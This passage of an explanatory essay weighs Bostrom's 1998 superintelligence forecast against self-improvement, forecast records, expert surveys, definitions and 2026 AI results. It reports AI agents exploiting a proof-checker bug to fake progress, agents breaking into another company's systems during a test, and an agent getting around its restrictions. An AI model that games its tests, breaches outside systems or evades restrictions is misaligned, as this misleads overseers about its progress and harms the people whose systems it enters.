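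Evaluation may be the more immediate problem. A machine that improves itself has to identify which changes are improvements, and an automatic test can be wrong. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but had no power to stop the cheating. A self-improving system with a similar flaw in its tests could appear to improve rapidly for a long time while getting better only at fooling the tests.

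These estimates come from people at a company trying to build such systems, who may give more weight to the offsets than to the frictions. Still, they don't claim to know which will be stronger. They say self-improvement might "fizzle out relatively quickly", and that nobody yet understands it well enough to predict.

### Whether people would build it anyway

Bostrom's fourth premise was that people would choose to build superintelligence if it were possible, and in 1998 he was "pretty confident" of this. He thought each step up to the human level would bring benefits. Companies would compete to sell better software, patients would want better drugs, workers would want relief from dull or dangerous jobs, and armies would want an advantage. He saw no natural point at which opponents could plausibly argue for going no further.

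Bostrom was more careful about what would happen after machines reached the human level. He thought strong political forces might then oppose further work, because superintelligence could threaten human supremacy or even survival. He expected developers to go ahead if they could guarantee that it would be harmless, and "probably" even if they couldn't. Some people, he argued, wouldn't mind if machines gradually replaced biological humans, and others would want the profit, knowledge or power too much for governments to agree on a ban and enforce it. He offered no evidence for this last claim, which is about politics.

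In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, tried to create the stopping point that Bostrom couldn't find. Its statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bostrom had expected opposition to come from "technophobes", but the more than 100,000 people who signed included Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group had started the rush to large networks in 2012.

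The statement has no legal force, and a law based on it would have to define what it prohibits. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That description is as vague about borderline cases as Bostrom's, and developers don't know exactly what a system can do until they have trained it. A workable ban would probably have to limit something inspectors can measure, such as the amount of computing used in training, which would also stop some harmless systems.

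AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it was pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted some security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused again after another agent got around its restrictions, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. All this comes from the companies' own announcements.

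The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of Bostrom's premise, that competition always overrides caution, because companies with a great deal to lose did hold back. But they did so over safety problems they could see in their own systems, and they all intended to resume work toward the same goal. A delay of weeks, or even several years, makes little difference to a forecast with a deadline of 2050.

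Genewein and colleagues expect pressure both to slow AI development and to continue it. They cite research in which the public supports regulating AI even when researchers point out that this would delay its benefits, and they think a large, visible accident could make further steps politically impossible. But a country that slows down alone may fear falling behind its rivals. MIRI argues that if one laboratory can build a superintelligence, others will be only weeks or decades from doing the same, so it isn't enough for the leader to stop.

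People sometimes choose not to pursue a valuable technology. Many countries prohibit human cloning, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. But cloning a person offers no military advantage and little profit, so there has been far less pressure to break those bans than there would be to break a ban on superintelligence.

The strain on a ban would also grow over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. If that continued, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $15,000 in eight. A ban on the most expensive AI work would have to restrain only a handful of companies and governments in 2026, but by the mid-2030s it might have to restrain anyone with $15,000 to spend.

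## The forecast dates and how they have fared

Anyone who wanted a date such as 2050 had to add a premise to Bostrom's four, based on a hardware trend or a hunch. People were predicting dates this way long before there was a transhumanist movement. In 1965 Good wrote, in a sentence Vinge later quoted, that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

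### What each forecast was about

The later forecasts are hard to compare because they are about different things. Moravec mainly predicted when computers would be as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil gave one date for the singularity and another for a machine that can pass the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer who published a book about Vinge's singularity in 1997, repeated dates he had heard from scientists.

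| Forecaster | Forecast of | Date | Position in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Within 30 years; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | The 30 years ran out in 2023; the range is open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers powerful enough for humanlike robots | The 2020s | Met, if his estimate of the brain is right |
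| Moravec, 1999 | Robots that reason like people | About 2040 | Open |
| Broderick, 1998 | The singularity | About 2050, perhaps as early as 2020 | Early date missed, later one open |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | The singularity | 2005 as a target, 2005 to 2030 as a guess | Target missed, guess open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | A case for about 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open, though programs have passed short versions |
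| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Only Good's forecast has failed outright. Vinge, Broderick and Yudkowsky each gave more than one date, of which an early one has passed and a later one is still to come. Several deadlines fall close together: 2029 for Kurzweil's Turing test, the end of 2030 for Vinge and Yudkowsky, and about 2033 for Bostrom.

Vinge gave two forecasts in the same passage. In March 1993 he wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would come "during the next thirty years", meaning by March 2023. He then recalled the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, and gave a range of years so that nobody could accuse him of moving the date.

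Vinge's forecast is easier to satisfy than Bostrom's because it requires a mind greater than a human one, but not one much better in practically every field. Vinge also allowed four ways of getting there. Computers might wake up, large networks might wake up together with their users, people might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. By 2030, somebody could well declare Vinge right even if there were no superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

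Vinge also described how his forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people believed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and there might never be a singularity. Progress did not level off then, so his forecast passed the one early test he had set for it.

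Moravec's date for hardware has held up best. A $2,000 graphics card from 2025 does about 10^14 operations per second, which matches his estimate for a human brain. The deadline for his separate forecast of humanlike robots is about 14 years away.

Kurzweil derived his 2045 date from hardware trends, according to the *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. The date is often taken as his forecast for the first superintelligence, but it is when he projects that computers will do radically more computing than all human minds together. A single machine could be much smarter than the best people long before that. The guide also lists a sceptical reply, which argued that human-level AI needs software too and that no route to the software would succeed by 2045. Both forecasts are still open.

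### How firmly they held them

Bostrom held his date loosely. In a 2008 postscript, written ten years after the paper appeared, he described it as only "the case for" superintelligence by that date, and gave this a less than 50% chance. He thought it was very uncertain whether and when superintelligence would arrive, and asked only that people take the possibility seriously. The postscript also makes his forecast almost impossible to refute, because "less than 50%" could mean 45% or 5%, and if 2033 passes without a superintelligence, that is the outcome he considered more likely.

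His own timetable supports the caution. On his slowest hardware schedule, AI researchers might not have a machine as powerful as a brain until 2034, just after the first third of the century, even if the software were ready.

By 2014 Bostrom had revised his forecast further. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of his book, quotes his summary of expert opinion, which gave human-level AI "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and a "non-trivial chance" of arriving considerably sooner or much later. Superintelligence might follow "perhaps fairly soon" afterwards. The summary thus replaced his earlier date for superintelligence with a later one for human-level AI, with no numerical probability.

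Yudkowsky wore, and may have sold, T-shirts that said "Singularity 2005", but he called this a target rather than a prediction. His actual guess was the same as Vinge's range. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if it happened tomorrow, and that he would have given it a 5% chance of happening when Douglas Lenat ran EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that invented its own rules of thumb. Broderick, who was warier, called the whole suggestion "profoundly suspect" and thought it a pity that the dates fell so close to the ones superstitious people had picked for the millennium. His firmest prediction, that nothing of the kind would happen within a decade, was correct.

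Kurzweil was much more confident. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, quote him calling the Turing test by 2029 one of his "key (and consistent)" predictions. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. In 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in five-minute chats, but the bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder for a machine. Armstrong also had volunteers grade the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009. They marked a little over 40% as true or weakly true and about as many as false or weakly false, while Kurzweil had given himself 86%.

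Good called his forecast only "more probable than not", so its failure is less damning than it looks. Suppose he meant 60%, and a sceptic at the time would have said 5%. The sceptic would have given the actual outcome a 95% chance, compared with Good's 40%, so the result favours the sceptic by about 2.4 to 1. That is some evidence about whose judgment to trust, but a single missed date can't provide much more.

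### Always twenty years away

One forecaster's record is too short to judge, so researchers have studied many forecasters together. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kaj Sotala of MIRI used a collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, 95 of which included a date. Two researchers had gathered the statements by searching the literature.

Armstrong reduced each forecast, whatever its form, to a single year for human-level AI. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He left the dates unchanged for forecasts of superintelligence or of something short of human level, because there were about as many of one as of the other. This is a reasonable way to graph such varied forecasts, but it loses a lot of information. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, for example,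 becomes 2017, a forecast that has already failed, although his actual range has not yet ended. The figures also don't show the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts often disagreed by fifty years. At most one date can be right, so most of the experts must be badly wrong. Experts and non-experts gave much the same spread of dates. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 forecasts (39%) by journalists and other amateurs. The 15 forecasts that had failed by 2012 looked much like the rest.

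They called the cluster around twenty years "weak evidence" of a bias, which seems about right, since two-thirds of the experts said something else. A person can also honestly answer "twenty years" every time. If they think a breakthrough has a constant 3.4% chance of happening each year, the point at which it becomes more likely than not is always about twenty years away. But they can't stay at 3.4% forever, because every year without a breakthrough is a reason to lower the figure.

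Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because psychologists find that experts do well on tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. Someone who forecasts the arrival of AI does it once and learns the result decades later. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", a lot of ordinary work, from "insight", a new idea. Project managers are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem from the nineteenth century, because the proof depends on an idea nobody has had yet. A forecaster who expects AI when computers reach a certain speed is treating its development as grind, and needs to show that no new insights are necessary.

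They gave Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example of forecasting by computer speed. That is slightly unfair, since the paper has a whole section on software. But the estimate in that section was a "wild guess" of fifteen years, and software was the part of the forecast that depended on insight. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five well-known cases one at a time. The first was the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped that a small group could make a significant advance in one summer.

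AI Impacts later cut the collection to 65 forecasts in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* by removing duplicates, survey results that had been counted as one person's view, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. In the typical forecast, human-level AI becomes more likely than not in the 2030s.

In the cleaned-up data, forecasts made before 2000 look about as far ahead as those made after it, which is some evidence against the common claim that AI researchers have always been absurdly optimistic. The exceptions are six forecasts from before 1980, all of which predicted a wait shorter than the median of 30 years. If forecasters then had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be 1.6%, the same as tossing six heads in a row.

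AI Impacts also found that forecasts differed greatly depending on who made them. Among forecasts since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers who worked specifically on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteered a forecast in public gave dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys, though the difference varied a good deal between surveys. People who think AI is a century away have little reason to write a book about it. Every forecaster in the table above chose to publish, so it makes sense to add some years to their dates.

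### Wishful thinking

The accusation that the singularity is a religion for computer enthusiasts is nearly as old as the idea, and transhumanists and their friends made it themselves. In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's ideas, the novelist David Brin placed the singularity in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of being through knowledge and skill. Earlier examples included Marxism, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter, and space colonies. He noticed that people with such hopes often have contempt for ordinary society, which tends to be unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

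Brin then said that he believed in the singularity anyway, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that people had to become much wiser soon or die. Although his comment was written to warn against wishful thinking, this is a clear example of it. The danger he described may be a good reason to want a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

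Anders Sandberg, whom Broderick quoted in the same symposium, was more worried about how the idea affected people's thinking. He distinguished several meanings of "singularity": a transformation into something beyond human understanding, a point where progress starts to slow, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. He thought the transformation was the most dangerous version because it suited people's existing religious habits so well. Believers ended discussions by saying that nothing after the singularity was predictable, much as others say that something is the will of God. They could also come to see the singularity as destiny and feel helpless. Max More likewise said that the idea combined technological excitement with Christian hopes for the end of the world, and that anything so attractive needed careful checking.

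People sometimes hope for things that then happen, so Brin's psychological explanation does not show that the dates are wrong. His list of earlier promises of transcendence is a bigger problem for the forecasters, because if most of those promises failed, the next one starts with poor odds, however sincere its supporters are. Alexander Chislenko also questioned extrapolation. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. People had extrapolated population, then energy use, then space travel, he noted, and each had slowed down before they moved on to computer speed. He suspected that people always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak.

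A more specific charge is that forecasters choose dates that will save them personally. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after two people whose remarks had suggested it. Armstrong and Sotala tested a version in which people predict that AI will arrive just before the end of their own expected lifespan. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate a life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

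That test leaves out a weaker version of the charge, that people choose any date they can hope to live to see. A young forecaster can do this with a date well before the end of his expected life. Yudkowsky would be 51 at the end of 2030, and Bostrom 60 in 2033. The older men fit the strict version better. Good was 84 at the end of the twentieth century, his deadline, and lived to 92, so he saw his forecast fail. Vinge would have been 86 at the end of 2030, but he died in 2024. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, and Broderick would have been 106 at the later of his dates.

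The correlation with age is a better test of both versions. If people chose dates so that AI would arrive within their own lifetimes, older forecasters would give shorter waits than younger ones. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation. This is good evidence that forecasters don't base their dates on their own life expectancy. Hope could still shorten predictions equally at every age, which would fit the early dates given by researchers on general AI. But those dates would also fit if the people who decide to work on general AI are those who already think it is close.

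### Asking the experts

Surveys avoid some of this, because they include people who would never have volunteered a date. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe several early ones. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would show adult human intelligence. The most common answer was more than 50 years, which has held up better than most published forecasts. (The paper prints his figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they may be counts.) At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 41% of 123 people said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Smaller polls at gatherings of enthusiasts in 2009 and 2011 produced dates between 2030 and 2050.

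Vincent Müller and Bostrom's survey, carried out in 2012 and 2013, is especially useful here because it covered superintelligence separately. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a philosophy conference on AI, participants in two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. Of these, 170 (31%) replied. They were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

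| Group | Replies | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years after it | Within 30 years after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| General AI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

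These are medians, so half the people in each group gave a lower answer. Across all groups, the median year was 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The averages are much later (2081 for a 50% chance) because a few people named years in the distant future. Seven people said the chance would never reach 50%.

In the survey's question, superintelligence meant a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. "Most" is weaker than the "practically every" of the early definition, but "every human" restores the comparison with the best specialists. Hardly anyone expected superintelligence within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The general AI group thought it very likely within 30 years, while the most cited researchers thought it about as likely as not. The paper's abstract says that experts expect superintelligence within 30 years of high-level machine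 intelligence, which is true of the combined figure but leaves out the difference between the groups.

The combined figures lean towards the enthusiasts, who sent 42% of the replies. Many of them had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised, and the invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The people who ignored the invitation may well have been the sceptics. Half of those who replied gave 2040 or earlier. Dominitz and Manski's reasoning about the Trump poll implies that the share of all 549 people invited who would have said so could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%.

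The survey has no question about superintelligence by 2050, but its answers imply a rough figure. If we spread the probability evenly over the years between the dates people gave, and assume that the wait for superintelligence doesn't depend on when high-level machine intelligence arrives, the median answers imply a chance of a little under 30% for all respondents and about 13% for the most cited researchers. Other ways of filling the gaps would give somewhat different numbers, but only an unusual one would put either group above 50%. So in 2013, at the end of a year in which large neural networks had begun to dominate the field, even this rather sympathetic sample thought the transhumanists' date was probably wrong.

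Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts have since run much bigger surveys. In 2023 they got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. When asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, researchers collectively gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Some researchers instead answered a question about when machines could fully automate every occupation, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same machine, so the gap of almost seventy years suggests that many researchers have no settled view, and that a survey's wording matters at least as much as the year it is run.

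### Forecasts in 2026

The most careful recent forecasts are also among those that put AGI furthest in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, by 2100, most of the panel will judge that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) expects it in 2047.

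The institute counted a machine as AGI only if it was better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is well above ordinary human ability but below Bostrom's superintelligence, which has to be much better than the best humans. The experts' forecasts imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance of superintelligence by then should be lower. The institute has warned that the experts may be too cautious, because AI systems have recently improved so much on tests that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

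The dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public. In late July 2026 it showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Both questions define AI by a list of tests, and neither is about superintelligence. For the later date, a machine has to pass a long Turing test, do well on exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car from instructions. A machine could do all of that without being better than nine out of ten lawyers, so part of the gap between 2032 and 2050 exists because people are forecasting different things.

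A few groups put a date on superintelligence itself. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence by about the start of 2028. They offered it as a plausible course of events, not a firm prediction, and have since revised their estimates. Even if superintelligence arrives ten years later than in the scenario, it will come more than a decade before the transhumanists' date of 2050.

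| Forecast | What it dates | Date | What it implies for superintelligence by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Human-level AI, for most professions | 50% by 2040 | A little under 30% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines better than workers at every task | 50% by 2047 | Probably below 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, with a high bar | 2050, if it comes by 2100 | Below about 40% |
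| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, by a list of tests | October 2032 | Leaves 18 years for the remaining step |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence | About the start of 2028 | Very likely |

If Metaculus is right about 2032, most of the remaining doubt is about the step from general AI to superintelligence. The table's only direct survey evidence on that step is more than a decade old. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a bit under a 50% chance of completing it within 18 years, the time from 2032 to 2050, and the most cited researchers gave about 30%. Both figures are interpolated, as before, from answers for two and 30 years. The respondents answered before AI systems were doing any real share of AI research, which is a reason to think they would give higher figures today.

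## How present AI systems compare with the definition

Checking a forecast of superintelligence by 2050 requires a way to tell when a machine qualifies. Bostrom never listed the fields his definition covers or said how many exceptions he would allow. Since 2023, several groups have tried to write a definition with a clearer threshold, and most have also raised or lowered it.

### Definitions since 2023

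Researchers at AI companies mostly use a scale called Levels of AGI or something close to it. The scale (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow, like a chess program, or general.

| Level | How well the system performs | General systems there in September 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Emerging | As well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
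| 2, Competent | At least as well as the median skilled adult | None |
| 3, Expert | At the 90th percentile or above | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At the 99th percentile or above | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everybody | None |

A general system at level 5 is an *artificial superintelligence*, or ASI. The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's written English is compared only with that of people who know the language. But unlike the early transhumanist definition, level 5 doesn't require a machine to be much better than the best human, so being slightly better at nearly everything would be enough.

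Morris and colleagues didn't say which tasks count or how many a system must pass. They expected the required share to be very high but probably not 100%, and were reluctant to commit even to 90%. They suggested that testers keep inventing new tasks until the only failures they can find are too strange to matter. This is a sensible method, but two teams might stop at different points. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to the scale for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of generality instead.

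The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban, restores the requirement that superintelligence exceed humans by a significant margin. Its phrases "significantly outperform" and "essentially all" are close to Bostrom's 1997 wording. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition: AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". This omits "significantly", and "most" could mean 51% of tasks, so the same campaign could be asking for a ban on two rather different kinds of AI.

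Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raised the threshold in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their definition, quoted in the LessWrong review *If anyone builds it everyone dies another semi outsider*, replaces the list of fields with "almost every sort of steering and prediction problem", where steering means choosing actions that bring about a result. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the book's website, distinguishes superhuman AI from superintelligence. A superhuman AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, though perhaps only mildly, and may still lose to them at a few tasks. A superintelligent AI is so capable that neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with it "in any practically important domain". Lawfare quotes the book's phrase "smarter than humanity collectively".

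On the same website, If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives a definition that lawyers might prefer. It defines an ASI as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A machine could meet this definition without being able to write a decent song, and nobody could safely test whether it did. The draft avoids the need for such a test by presuming that anyone who breaks its limits on AI development is trying to build an ASI, so inspectors would only have to check the limits.

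Genewein and colleagues also require the machine to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. With 30,000 experts, that means doing 300,000 person-years of work in one year. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because better tools would make them harder to beat, and with no limit on tools they could build an ASI first and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues chose such a demanding standard partly to avoid deciding whether a million copies of one AI are an individual or a group. They accept that a machine that only matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a lesser form of superintelligence.

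To see how far these definitions disagree, suppose that 100 cognitive tasks cover everything people care about, and that a system beats the best human by a wide margin at 92 of them and narrowly at three. It loses at the other five, none of which involves scientific creativity, wisdom or social skills. A research organisation with thousands of staff still outperforms it on very large projects.

| Definition | Is the system a superintelligence? |
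| --- | --- |
| Hardin's press release | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Yes, if 95 tasks in 100 are enough |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Yes, if he would allow one exception in ten |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | Only if 92 in 100 is "essentially all" |
| If Anyone Builds It | No, only superhuman |
| Genewein and colleagues | No |
| If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty | Nobody can tell from the scores |

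The American government now uses the word "superintelligence" without setting a threshold for it. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as a voluntary framework with four layers of oversight: a company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord doesn't appear to define superintelligence. The long passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* are about companies' duty to develop their "technology" safely. On the same day Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition, which also suggests that the accord doesn't contain one.

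The order also directed the government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. This usage covers ordinary AI systems, such as a department's spam filter. Trump explained the choice by saying that "the word super is the best word of all", which has no bearing on whether any machine meets Bostrom's definition.

### Scientific creativity

Bostrom named three fields in which a superintelligence must excel, and the most striking recent results are in the first. FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.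 Between these results, in June 2026, Epoch revised FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems, and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43.

No single mathematician could solve all of Tier 4, because the problems come from too many specialised areas. But each problem was written by someone who knows the answer. Bostrom probably had in mind a comparison with the best specialist in each area, and by that standard a perfect score would show only that an AI had matched the specialists, except in speed, where it would be ahead.

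Unsolved problems have no such ceiling. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, and Thomas Bloom's website marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. He withdrew the claim after Bloom explained that "open" only meant he himself knew of no solution, and that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. In January 2026 *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* described a Google DeepMind team's run through 700 problems marked as open. The team settled 13, eight by finding an old solution. The other five solutions seemed to be new, but the team thought those problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

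Later claims are much bigger. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a claimed result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Both bear on problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for generations. Genewein and colleagues mention the manuscripts in a revised version of their paper, along with a proof about the equations of fluid flow and "candidate refutations" of a standard conjecture on how hard some problems are for computers to solve.

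Many of the 722 manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean proof is very unlikely to contain a logical error, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI has warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and nobody outside the company has had time to go through them. At a month per manuscript, one expert would need 60 years to check them all. The number of manuscripts is also a poor measure of creativity, since a few deep results would count for more than hundreds of routine ones. If the two famous claims are correct, though, it will be hard to deny that a machine at least equals the best specialists in parts of mathematics.

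Experimental research has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't have read the answers, since the papers weren't public. They did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors judged the two results and rejected both. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

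Two rejections are weak evidence that the agents do worse than ordinary researchers. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of human submissions, and at that rate a person who submitted two papers would have both rejected 56% of the time. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The result is stronger evidence that the agents are not superintelligent. A researcher much better than the best humans should convince the judges nearly every time, and with a 95% success rate, the chance of two failures in a row would be 1 in 400. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the result applies to the systems of mid-2026 and may already be out of date.

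### Social skills and general wisdom

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, provides good evidence on social skills. It compared AI systems with champion debaters and with professional canvassers who ask for donations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a better measure of persuasion than asking people whether they feel convinced.

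Few AI tests compare a machine with champions, so this one comes closer than most to Bostrom's "best human brains", and a threefold advantage seems large enough to count as "much". But the importance of that ratio depends on how often the canvassers succeeded. If they persuaded 4 people in 100 to give money and the machine persuaded 12 (invented figures), the machine would still have failed to persuade 88.

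Persuasion is also only one social skill. The experiment did not test comforting a friend, settling a quarrel between colleagues, or keeping a team together for five years, all of which depend on relationships that outlast one encounter. It is unclear whether every way of persuading people should count, since few would call a person wise for winning arguments with inaccurate claims. In an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

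Psychologists have tried to measure general wisdom for decades. In the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, people think aloud about a problem, such as how to respond to a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters score the answers on five criteria, including knowledge of life and the handling of uncertainty. Someone who says only that 15 is too young gets a low score. To give a better answer, a person might ask whether the girl is dying or lives in a country where people marry at that age. Other psychologists use questionnaires in which people rate how well statements describe them.

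Neither method works well for a language model. A questionnaire relies on the respondent having a life to describe, and a program can choose whichever answers score best. Thoughtful-sounding paragraphs about other people's problems score well under the Berlin method, and chatbots produce these easily after training on a vast amount of advice. Even in studies of people, the measures use quite different definitions of wisdom, and Judith Glück and colleagues warned in 2013 that the choice of measure could strongly affect the results.

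Superhuman wisdom is also hard to test because no one can name the wisest person alive, as they could name the world chess champion, and the consequences of a wise decision may take thirty years to appear. Some parts of wisdom are easier to test. Morris and colleagues want any benchmark for AGI to include knowing when to ask for help, which requires a system to know the limits of its own ability. A tester can check this by collecting all the answers a system was 80% sure of and counting whether about 80% are right. But a weather forecaster can pass that test too, and a system that knows how often it is wrong may still not know what is worth doing. No accepted test of superhuman wisdom exists, so anyone who claims that a machine has or lacks it is relying on judgment.

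### When the test decides the result

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and goal of each game by trial and error, and ordinary people can solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

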